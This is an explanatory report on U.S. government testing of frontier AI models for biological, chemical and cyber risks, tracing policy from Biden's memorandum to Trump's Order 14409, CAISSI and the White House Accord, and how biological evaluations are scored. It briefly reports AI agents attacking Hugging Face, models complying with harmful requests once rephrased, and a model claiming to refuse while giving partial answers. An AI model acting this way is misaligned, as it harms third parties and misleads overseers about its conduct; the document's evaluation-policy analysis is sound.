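Biological and chemical weapons became an explicit part of the institute's job on October 24, 2024, when Biden signed a memorandum that his order had called for. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually known as NSM-25 or Memorandum 25, made the institute the government's main point of contact with AI developers. It also assigned the institute to lead voluntary, unclassified testing before release for risks in "cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons, system autonomy," and other areas as needed. The Energy Department would lead on nuclear risks, and the NSA would run classified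 cyber tests.

Biden gave most of these tasks a deadline in days. Counted from the signing, they come to the following dates:

| Agency | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Develop rapid classified tests of a model's ability to assist cyberattacks | February 21, 2025 |
| Energy Department, through the NNSA | Seek to develop rapid tests for nuclear and radiological risks | February 21, 2025 |
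| AI Safety Institute | Try to test at least two frontier models before release | April 22, 2025 |
| AI Safety Institute | Issue guidance to developers on testing and managing risks | April 22, 2025 |
| Energy Department | Complete its first nuclear and radiological evaluations of a frontier model | April 22, 2025 |
| Energy, Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute | Write a roadmap for classified chemical and biological evaluations | May 22, 2025 |
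| Energy Department | Set up a pilot project able to run classified chemical and biological tests | July 21, 2025 |
| AI Safety Institute and Energy Department, separately | Send the president a first annual report on their evaluations | July 21, 2025 |

Classified biological testing was well behind nuclear testing, despite the attention to biology. The Energy Department had four months to prepare nuclear tests and, once it received a model, 30 days to finish the first evaluations. Over the same period, officials working on biology were expected only to plan their tests in a roadmap. The memorandum required the roadmap to include safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for "offensive capability development," which suggests one reason for the slower pace. The United States has renounced biological weapons by treaty, and a secret federal program to find out whether AI can help make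 them could look to other governments like a breach.

The memorandum also covered risks other than weapons. The institute's unclassified tests were to address privacy, discrimination, freedom of expression and other rights "as appropriate," so the institute could decide how much of this to do. Its guidance for developers had to cover the use of models to harass or impersonate people. Testing for "system autonomy" included checking whether a model could carry out malicious acts by itself or automate the development of other dangerous models.

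The earliest of these deadlines fell a month after Biden left office, so NSM-25 is good evidence of what his administration wanted but much weaker evidence of what it did.

### TRAINS and the draft guidelines

Biden's officials started some of this work before January 2025. On November 20, 2024, the institute set up the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the group would test models for radiological and nuclear, chemical and biological, and cyber risks, as well as risks involving infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. The first members came from the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. They would share expertise and equipment, develop benchmarks,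 and jointly conduct risk assessments and red-teaming.

TRAINS is the best evidence for continuity, because Trump's officials kept and enlarged it. In May 2026, NIST added a note to the TRAINS announcement saying that the group had continued to expand under CAISI and had participants from more than ten agencies. Officials would probably not have recruited more agencies if they wanted to abandon Biden's approach to weapons testing, though the expansion doesn't show how many models the group has tested.

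In the July 2024 first draft of NIST AI 800-1, its guidelines for developers, the U.S. AI Safety Institute gave "a novel biological weapon" as its example of an emerging misuse risk. The second draft, NIST (2025), came out on January 15, 2025, five days before Biden left office, and was open for comment until March 15, after Trump became president. It has a 16-page appendix on chemical and biological misuse and a separate appendix on cyberattacks. The draft recommends that developers identify the ways people might misuse a model, plan for them, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, reduce it before release, watch for misuse afterward, and publish what they have done. The guidelines are voluntary and do not cover accidents.

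The U.S. AI Safety Institute acknowledged in this draft how little testers knew. It warned that an early benchmark that takes little effort to run may suggest a danger that disappears under more realistic conditions, that fully imitating an attacker may be too dangerous or unethical to attempt, and that models trained to refuse harmful requests often comply when a user rephrases them. Doubts about how much a test can prove were therefore part of federal policy before Trump's officials began to speak of "demonstrable" risks.

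### What Trump revoked and what he kept

Trump revoked Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, through Order 14148, which the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists as "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions." The revocation removed the basis for the reporting duty, and with it the special threshold for biological models, but did not close the AI Safety Institute. NSM-25, a separate document, remained in place until Trump replaced it in 2026.

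For a few months it was unclear whether the institute's work would continue. In February Vice President Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity," not AI safety, according to the law firm Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan*. On June 3, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI.

Lutnick presented this as a break with the past. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that officials had long used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security." The statement uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name.

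The duties Lutnick gave CAISI are much closer to Biden's policy. Biden had made the institute the "primary" government "point of contact" for developers, and Lutnick made CAISI "industry's primary point of contact." Both men had the center lead voluntary, unclassified evaluations. Biden's list of risks began with "cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons," and Lutnick told CAISI to focus on "cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons." Neither list includes nuclear weapons, presumably because the Energy Department was already responsible for evaluating nuclear risks.

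Lutnick added the word "demonstrable" to the list and left out system autonomy, the risk of a model causing harm without a malicious user. He introduced his three risks with "such as," so CAISI remained free to test for others. But an agency with little money tends to start with the risks its leaders have named.

Lutnick also gave the center tasks it did not have under Biden. CAISI would assess foreign adversaries' AI systems for backdoors and "malign foreign influence," track the adoption of foreign AI, and defend American companies abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation."

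The administration's broader strategy, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), followed in July 2025. It has one section on keeping the government "at the Forefront of Evaluating National Security Risks in Frontier Models" and another called "Invest in Biosecurity." Under the plan, CAISI would work with developers to evaluate their frontier models. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that agencies with expertise in cyber and CBRNE (the E is for explosives) risks would take part. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the plan also prioritized recruiting for this work at NIST and other agencies. Hopkins found the plan's passage on evaluation consistent with both Lutnick's statement and a similar provision in Biden's memorandum.

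Steptoe's lawyers noticed "seeming nods to AI safety" elsewhere in the plan, including passages on controlling AI systems, understanding their inner workings, and watching for unforeseen risks. These subjects overlap with the autonomy testing that Lutnick had left out a month earlier, so the administration had not lost interest in them altogether, but CAISI's instructions did not clearly cover them.

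The plan differs most from Biden's policy in how it treats bias. According to the encyclopedia article *AI Action Plan*, the plan directs NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI risk framework. It also directs agencies to buy large language models only from developers whose systems are "free from top-down ideological bias," and CAISI to check whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's messaging. The federal government therefore continued to examine models for political slant as well as physical harm, but changed which slants it considered a problem.

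### The two sets of policies compared

| | Biden, 2023–24 | Trump, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks named | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, threats to infrastructure, loss of human control; also fraud, discrimination and disinformation | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons; in the Action Plan, also nuclear, radiological and explosive weapons; security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' AI |
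| Lead agency | AISI for unclassified tests, Energy Department for nuclear, NSA for classified cyber | CAISI for unclassified tests, in coordination with defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies |
| Voluntary or mandatory testing | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Classified work | Ordered for cyber and nuclear risks, at the planning stage for chemical and biological ones | Outside CAISI's lead role; NSM-25 still in place |
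| Reporting duties | Required above 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data | None |
| Bias and rights | A guiding principle of the order, and part of AISI's testing "as appropriate" | References to diversity and misinformation to go; federal purchases limited to models without "ideological bias" |
| International role | Network of safety institutes, close work with Britain | Resist foreign regulation, seek U.S. dominance of technical standards, evaluate foreign models |

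The international row needs qualification, because Biden's network was not mainly about weapons either. When its members first met in San Francisco in November 2024, they announced money for research on detecting AI-generated content and reducing its risks. The trade association SIIA reports that South Korea pledged $7.2 million over four years and that the U.S. Agency for International Development gave $3.8 million. A weaker network would have hurt the government's work on AI-generated content more than its work on biosecurity. However, American testers also worked with the British institute to test Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and a weaker network could have hurt that work too.

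### A new name or a new purpose?

Observers disagreed about what had happened to the center. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement published by MacKenzie, Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and saw it as a sign of bipartisan support. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that CAISI would focus more on the potential of commercial AI while continuing to test and write guidance. The Institute for Law & AI, commenting on the Action Plan, argued that guarding against CBRNE weapons "should be a bipartisan priority."

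Others believed what Lutnick said. The day after the announcement, Carvao (2025), writing at the Harvard Kennedy School, saw a continuing commitment to standards but a shift in emphasis from safety to "secure innovation." By July, Carvao saw the renaming as a sign of "a deeper change in national priorities," away from long-term risk and public accountability and toward speed and competitiveness. Republicans on the House science committee also described more than a change of name, writing in a document for a January 2026 hearing that Lutnick had "restructured the institute and its responsibilities" (House Science Committee, 2026).

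Lutnick's own explanation is the least convincing of these, at least as an account of the institute. The institute had no power to regulate anyone, and companies gave it access by choice. His complaint about regulation fits Order 14110 better, since the order imposed a duty on developers, but Trump had revoked it more than four months earlier. The charge of censorship presumably refers to Biden's work on discrimination and false content, yet Biden's memorandum directed the institute to consider rights including "freedom of expression." Carvao also noticed a contradiction in Lutnick's promise that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards" while their systems would "remain secure to our national security standards."

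The people who saw only a new name have the better case on testing chatbots for biological, chemical and cyber risks. The center stayed at NIST and kept its interagency taskforce and nearly the same list of risks. CAISI was as concerned as AISI had been about chatbots that could help a novice toward a biological weapon. Carvao is right that the policy around this testing changed. Officials had to look after civil rights and cooperate with other countries' safety institutes under Biden, and promote American products and resist foreign rules under Trump.

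The claim of continuity is weakest for information about models whose developers do not come forward. In 2024, a company that trained a large model on genome data above the reporting threshold would have had to tell the government that the model existed, how it was protected, and what any tests for help with biological weapons had found, even if the company did not want to deal with the AI Safety Institute. A year later, it would not have had to report any of this. The change weakened the biological focus itself, and it mattered most for biological design tools, because the 2024 agreements were with companies best known for chatbots.

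The size of the loss depends on how much officials would have learned from the reports. A company that ran no tests had no results to hand over, and a developer could have stayed just below the threshold. But even a list of the large models in training would have helped testers decide whom to approach, and a voluntary system does not provide one. CNAS (2025) urged the White House science office to prepare a plan for making information sharing and testing mandatory, in case the voluntary approach failed.

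Trump has since partly returned to Biden's approach. The Congressional Research Service notes that some tasks in his June 2026 order resemble those in the Biden order he revoked. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers can ask the government whether a model they are building counts as a covered frontier model, and can give the government access if it does. Both steps are voluntary. The category depends on a model's cyber capabilities, so a dangerous biological model without them would fall outside it.

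## Who does the testing now, and with what authority?

As of the end of 2026, CAISSI and the NSA lead federal testing of frontier models, and neither can make a developer take part. Six AI companies have also promised the White House they will hire outside auditors.

| Tester | What it examines | Source of the job | Publication of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Biological, chemical and cyber abilities, in unclassified tests | Commerce Department instructions, the 2025 AI Action Plan, agreements with developers | Rare since June 2026 |
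| NSA | Cyber abilities, in classified tests | Executive Order 14409 | None; developers and researchers may see assessments "as appropriate" |
| Outside auditors | Whether a company's internal controls work | White House Accord of September 2026 | No duty to publish |

During 2026 President Trump gave the security agencies more authority over AI testing, mainly because new models had become very good at hacking. Biological testing stayed with the civilian center. But White House officials restricted what the center could publish, and Trump replaced the presidential memorandum that had made biosecurity part of the center's job.

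### A director removed and an announcement withdrawn

In April 2026 a former Anthropic researcher became director of the center, then still called CAISI. Within days the White House asked him to resign. Some officials blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a republished Wall Street Journal article. His replacement resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has also been acting director, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

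The White House was rethinking its approach to AI at the same time. Anthropic had built a model called Mythos that could find software flaws very quickly, and had withheld it from the public as too dangerous. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), the administration had set out to free AI from government constraints, but by early May it was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful models. The new danger was hacking, and most of the policies that followed focused on it.

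That month CAISI announced that it would work with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI while the White House completed an executive order. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with the center since the Biden years, so the new agreements would have extended its access to most of the leading American developers. White House officials told CAISI to take the announcement down, though this did not necessarily end the agreements. NIST's *Careers at CAISI*, a recruitment page updated on September 30, describes leading companies as voluntary partners in evaluating their most capable models before deployment.

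Trump signed the order on June 2. It gives the government 30 days to review a model, down from 90 in the stricter draft he had put off signing in May, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

### What Order 14409 covers

In Section 3 of Order 14409, which deals with testing, Trump gave the Treasury Department, the NSA and CISA 60 days to design two things, in consultation with several White House offices and with the Commerce Department through the director of NIST.

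One was a classified benchmarking process to measure models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting others in the Defense Department, the National Cyber Director, the White House science adviser and CISA. The Commerce Department, which houses the testing center, has a say in designing the process but is not on this second list, so it has no stated part in the decision. "Such a determination" could mean setting the threshold or deciding whether a particular model meets it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu takes it to mean both, and objects that one official would set the standard and also judge who meets it.

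The other was the voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners," such as operators of critical infrastructure. The government helps choose these partners, who may get the models well before the public does. The order sets no minimum period for the government's access. Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, warned that outside evaluators have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the short time companies allow them.

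Agencies can't use the order to create a licensing system, but they keep any powers they have under other laws. That same month, the government used a stronger power to allow only citizens to access two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website. The Congressional Research Service says the government required a suspension, and suggests that Congress consider such actions alongside the voluntary order. Companies now know that the government may intervene whether or not they volunteer a model for review.

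The order has no provision on biological or chemical weapons. It leaves out biological models that are weak at hacking, as most design tools are. The best general-purpose models tend to be strong at both biology and hacking, so the NSA will probably cover them, but the order calls for measuring only their cyber abilities. Agencies could also use the 30 days to test a covered model for biological risks if the developer agreed, but the order does not call for it.

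In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, compiled by Rosen and O'Brien, Bearman argued on the day Trump signed the order that the designation should also take account of CBRN capabilities and of a model's ability to speed up AI research on its own. Otherwise, he wrote, the government might not see other dangers "before they materialize." Joe O'Brien, also of IAPS, wanted the NSA to consider models that companies use only internally, since developers use their best models in-house long before they release them, and never release some of them.

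Under Bearman's proposal, other agencies would have to write the biological tests and interpret the results, because the NSA's expertise is in codes and computer networks. The Energy Department, Homeland Security and the NIST center could do this, but the order would have to give them a larger part in the decision.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each called the order an important step. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, also welcomed it, but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled," according to Newsday. Ten days later, Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) concluded that the policy was about cybersecurity and national security rather than AI safety more broadly.

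### The memorandum that replaced Biden's

Three days after the order, Trump signed NSPM-11, a national security memorandum titled *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026). It "rescinds and replaces" Biden's Memorandum 25, which had divided the testing of AI models for weapons risks among the NIST center, the Energy Department and the NSA.

The public text of NSPM-11 does not change that division of work. It mentions neither CAISI nor biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Trump addressed it to 15 officials, not including the commerce secretary.

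The memorandum is mainly about getting AI to the military and intelligence agencies, and the threats it covers are threats to that goal. One is the theft of American models, including through "distillation attacks," in which someone trains a copy on the original model's answers. Another is foreign AI, which the intelligence agencies are to study. A third is that a supplier could switch off or alter a system the military depends on.

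The memorandum also calls for testing, but of a different kind. The Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence had until October 3 to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. Agencies must make sure that the AI they adopt is reliable, secure and controllable. Checking for those qualities does little to show whether the same model would help a terrorist. The memorandum does encourage joint red-teaming exercises with AI companies, which could extend to weapons risks, but that passage is about protecting the companies' technology.

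Trump also ordered a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues", due by September 3. The annex may assign biological and nuclear testing to particular agencies even though the public text does not, but outsiders have no way to check.

Without Memorandum 25, the center's public mandate for biological testing comes from Commerce Secretary Lutnick's 2025 instructions and from the AI Action Plan. A commerce secretary could change those instructions without consulting Congress. The Energy Department still has its weapons scientists and laboratories, but it no longer has public instructions to lead on nuclear evaluations and to prepare classified chemical and biological ones.

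Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, read the order and the memorandum as a sign of a "more cautious, custodial stance." Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation told NOTUS that the order was "an immense shift" in tone from a White House that had rejected AI safety as a concern. Klare and MacKenzie are right about hacking, but the public texts of the order and the memorandum show no new caution about biology.

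### The halt to publication

About a week after Trump signed the order, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration implemented the order. The center continued to evaluate models internally.

The Hindustan Times article, which relies on unnamed sources, describes a struggle for control. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pushed for security to count for more in evaluations. Some of their colleagues were upset that the order seemed to create a new group to do work CAISI was already doing. OpenAI urged officials to preserve CAISI's power. White House adviser David Sacks worried that an overzealous testing process would slow the release of models, whoever ran it. A White House spokeswoman said the whole administration was working closely together.

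Despite the halt, on July 17 the center released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a Chinese open-weight model that includes a finding on its biological safeguards. Officials may have found it easier to approve because it concerned a foreign competitor's product and revealed no American company's secrets. In mid-November, a NIST list of recent AI news included CAISI's evaluation of another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, but no assessment of an American one.

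The center has also published guidance. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents take serious actions without being told to, such as cutting off the agent, keeping evidence and notifying the government. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies released it on October 16, and it was the first government effort of its kind. On November 2, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a related May workshop attended by more than 400 people. These documents may help companies contain a rogue agent, but they don't show what any particular model can do.

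The Associated Press's report that the center "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore slightly overstated. But the public no longer gets the more useful part, up-to-date results on the models that most Americans use. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped.

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the start of August and kept it confidential. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported complaints from smaller developers. A company outside the discussions can hardly prepare for a review without knowing the criteria.

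Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The public learned of OpenAI's submission of its Astra model only because its chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioned it in an interview. He called the process "productive." The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, wrote to ask the White House to release the framework. Until the White House does, outsiders cannot tell whether the reviews cover biology, which the order neither requires nor forbids.

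### From CAISI to CAISSI

Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence," or SI. He signed an executive order telling federal agencies to use his term, according to RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026). CAISI therefore became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but it still tests ordinary commercial models.

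The center's mission barely changed, and its stated responsibility for biology is the same as it was before Order 14409. NIST's current version of the mission lists the same three risks as the 2025 version, which SSTI, an organization that follows science policy, reprinted at the time. The main difference is that "SI" replaces "AI." According to the recruitment page, the center received 17 tasks under the AI Action Plan, and these "remain relevant."

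On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, heads it. The other members Trump named were Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. None of them leads a health agency or the Energy Department, where much of the government's biological and nuclear expertise is. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), one of the group's jobs is to consider whether existing liability laws can hold AI companies accountable for wrongdoing.

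On November 8 the Associated Press reported that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Two former officials with knowledge of the discussions described the arrangement on condition of anonymity. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the center. Officially, the center still reports to the director of NIST.

Critics cited by the news agency feared that under the arrangement, political appointees might change or bury findings on anything from cybersecurity to bioweapons to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the center more attention and money. Both outcomes are possible, but the critics' fear has a precedent, since White House officials had already told the center in May and June what it could not publish.

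### The White House Accord

Trump's other approach has been to ask the companies to police themselves. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, recount. They promised four layers of oversight:

- controls on a model's behavior during training and after release
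- an internal team to check that the controls work
- an outside auditor to check them independently
- a committee of independent board members to read the audits and make sure the company fixes any problems

In Baker Botts' summary, the controls are to track "model alignment across cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats." Alignment here means whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The aim is to keep models from hacking or from accessing technical systems in unintended ways. That makes sense after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, but it suits biological weapons poorly, because a chatbot can give a terrorist good laboratory advice without breaking into anything. On a narrow reading of the Accord, the companies could keep their promise without ever measuring biological uplift.

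Members of the Super Intelligence Force met the companies on December 3 and set deadlines. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor "to monitor model safety," and announce how it will introduce the controls, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. By January 31, 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls and will "aim to" have the board committees meet. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as "nonbinding."

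*US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes more of the White House statement, which calls for controls in "critical areas, including cybersecurity and biosecurity." The companies' controls are thus meant to cover biosecurity, and the auditors will deal with it only to the extent that they check those controls. The officials and companies had not agreed on a full list of critical areas, according to IT之家 (2026), a Chinese technology site that relayed Semafor's reporting. The auditors are due to start a month before the minimum standards are ready, so at first they may have little to audit against.

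The administration has not explained how it will check that the companies comply. The companies choose and pay their auditors, and can limit what the auditors see. When the companies signed, the White House was considering whether to give the commitments legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. In comments to the Associated Press, Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, asked what role government testing has if the largest companies set up their own evaluations or hire someone else to do them. One answer is that an auditor can check whether a company follows its own rules, while a government tester can judge whether the rules are good enough, provided the government has its own measurements.

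### Money and people

The center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what Britain spends on its counterpart. It uses contractors for some of its biology work. In October 2025 it chose Signature Science (2025), a Texas company, to develop benchmarks for the chemical and biological capabilities of frontier models, with orders capped at $3 million.

One of the center's six main teams works on chemistry and biology. Its members write benchmarks, run evaluations, and test how well AI can predict or design biological molecules, so they study some of the abilities of biological design tools as well as chatbots. NIST describes all the teams as small, and none was hiring when NIST updated the recruitment page at the end of September. Employees must be U.S. citizens and work in person in Washington or San Francisco, which rules out many specialists.

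Testers also need colleagues elsewhere in government who can interpret a worrying result and act on it, and the government has lost many of them. By the end of Biden's term, as many as 30 people at the White House worked on biological security, according to an August 2026 Washington Post article republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*. The team shrank quickly after Trump returned. Three former officials said that at times nobody at the White House worked only on biosecurity. Those who filled in included a junior fellow without a security clearance, a part-timer from RAND, two CIA employees with little background in the field and an Air Force doctor.

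The White House removed everyone from its pandemic preparedness office, then revived the office when Ebola spread in Africa in spring 2026. It also closed the National Security Council's health security unit, according to two former officials. Reorganizations broke up the parts of Homeland Security and of the intelligence director's office that dealt with biological threats. The testing center relies on Homeland Security, among other agencies, for expertise, so the losses probably affect testing directly.

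A White House official did not address the staffing changes but told the Post that the administration's commitment to AI and biological safety was "clear and ongoing." The official called the Biden-era policy on screening orders of synthetic DNA inadequate despite the number of people who had worked on it. A large staff does not guarantee a good policy, but the replacement Trump had asked for by August 2025 had still not appeared a year after that deadline.

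There were some signs of renewed interest by August. OpenAI had recently briefed the White House and half a dozen agencies on biological risks, and Politico reported a new initiative involving the White House cyber office and a senior health official. The administration's NSPM-11 also calls for a reserve of AI experts from outside government. This resembles the corps of pre-cleared specialists that Rosen and O'Brien's colleagues at IAPS recommended for emergencies, including biological ones. The reserve would help more in a crisis than with routine testing, which needs people who stay long enough to improve the tests.

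### Secret tests or published ones?

One argument for giving the security agencies control is that testing needs secrecy. Attackers could use a detailed report on what a model can do for them, and test questions lose their value if developers can train on them. Security agencies also know more about who might attack and how. Under Order 14409, they can arrange for infrastructure operators to use a powerful model to fix their own systems before criminals get a similar one. And a president is more likely to listen to his intelligence chief than to a small office at a measurement agency.

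The case for a civilian body is that outsiders can check its work. The Associated Press compares AI testing with the work of federal researchers who crash-test cars, publish the results and use them to set national standards. Outside scientists can find mistakes in a published method, and hospitals and state governments can use published results to choose a model. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, told the news agency that decisions of such public consequence "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye."

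The comparison with cars is weaker for biology. Reading how a bumper crumples doesn't make anyone a more dangerous driver, but a report on which steps of weapon-making a model handles well could help someone make a weapon. That risk is a reason to keep the questions, answers and detailed findings secret, but a much weaker reason to hide the overall result. In its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI disclosed that the model blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did, but it did not reveal the questions.

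The security agencies also have a conflict of interest. In NSPM-11, Trump told the national security agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff "without delay." That makes the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies major customers for the models that the NSA, which is part of both, is supposed to judge. CAISSI, a civilian center, has conflicts too, because it has to promote American AI abroad as well as test it, and it relies on the companies' goodwill for access.

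Liu's proposal for the Federation of American Scientists would keep the tests classified but add an outside check. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the NSA's evaluation standards. These centers already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. The NSA would still make the final decision. NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Liu acknowledges that another assessor would add time and expense, but considers this manageable because the centers already work for the Defense Department.

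Her proposal concerns cyber tests, but it could work at least as well for biology. Most of the Energy Department's national laboratories are also federally funded research centers, and they have biologists and weapons experts with security clearances. They could run or check the most sensitive tests while CAISSI ran the unclassified ones and published a summary of both sets. The government would not need new legal powers, but it would have to pay for the work and let CAISSI publish again.

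## How is a model's biological ability tested without human participants?

Testers give biological questions and tasks to the model itself and compare its results with those of human experts. They can do this quickly enough to test every new model. During eight days of access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, SecureBio, a nonprofit research organization, ran a set of benchmarks and had its experts question the model for about 22 hours. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes SecureBio's aim as getting past "does the model know biology" to whether it meaningfully expands someone's ability to do harm. Testing a model on its own gives good evidence of what it knows, but it takes more argument to show that this knowledge would help someone do harm.

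### An evaluation from start to finish

In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the strongest model OpenAI has released widely, the company chooses tests to fit specific threat scenarios. One scenario, for example, is a novice trying to make a known biological threat. OpenAI supposes that laboratory work would be the hardest part for a novice, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, so it uses four tests of those skills. For an expert trying to create a new threat, it tests design ability instead.

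Testers must then turn the scenario into tasks that are safe to write down. They don't want to spell out the steps of making a weapon or keep a file of correct answers, so they usually ask about ordinary laboratory work that takes similar skills. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) argues that these substitutes can mislead. Less public information is available about laboratory work with a dangerous, controlled pathogen than with a harmless one, but more is available about its past use as a weapon. A model trained on public text may therefore do better or worse with the dangerous pathogen than with the substitute. The paper also criticizes most benchmarks for checking whether an answer is right without measuring uplift.

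Their own 1,010 questions can include real pathogens. The questions have no answer key, so a leak would reveal less, but people have to grade the answers. Ackerman and colleagues needed 15 experts to grade one model's answers.

Testers also need the right version of the model. The public version refuses many biological questions, so developers sometimes provide a "helpful-only" version, which has no filters and isn't trained to refuse. Tests on that version show what someone could get from the model after stealing it or defeating its safeguards, while tests on the public version show what an ordinary user could get. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI switched off the filters but supplied versions that still refused so many protein design tasks that SecureBio (2026) could conclude little from the rest.

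A model's first attempt usually understates what it can do. When the U.S. and British AI safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, staff ran practice tasks, read the logs, and changed their prompts and software wherever these had caused the model to fail. They then ran the full tests, found more faults, fixed what they could, and ran everything again (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). o1 did much better on questions about DNA and protein sequences when it had a programming tool and standard biology packages. On a set of questions about cloning DNA, it matched the human experts only when testers ran it 20 times and took its most frequent answer. Real users have more time than testers to find such improvements, so even careful testing probably produces scores that are somewhat too low.

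Refusals make these tests harder to score. One of OpenAI's four tests has 60 multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. Astra answered 38 of them correctly, or 63%. OpenAI then counted every refusal as a correct answer, which raised the score to 54, or 90%. The expert benchmark was 80%, so whether Astra reached expert level depends on how its 16 refusals are scored. OpenAI's method gives a cautious upper limit, since a model that refuses a question may or may not know the answer. SecureBio instead leaves refused questions out, but this is also imperfect because GPT-5.5 sometimes said it was refusing and then gave part of the answer.

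Evaluators then compare the model's score with human scores. OpenAI usually sets its bar at the 80th percentile of the experts who took the test, a score that four-fifths of them did not exceed. One of its tests has a baseline of only 12 scientists, so the bar depends on the results of two or three people. The experts also don't always answer every question. On one SecureBio benchmark, the only human who outscored GPT-5.5 had answered just two questions.

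The last step is to judge what the score implies. Astra passed the threshold on three of the four troubleshooting tests when refusals were counted as successes. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the model as able to give novices meaningful help, but said laboratory studies with people might still change that conclusion.

### Written questions

The simplest tests measure background knowledge. The biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) has more than 1,200 multiple-choice questions on concepts a weapon-maker would need. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, o1 scored about 87% on WMDP, against 60% for human experts. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, ran 27 models on eight benchmarks and found that several matched or outperformed the experts on WMDP's biology questions. Testers learn little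 from giving a new model such a test, since they already know it will do well.

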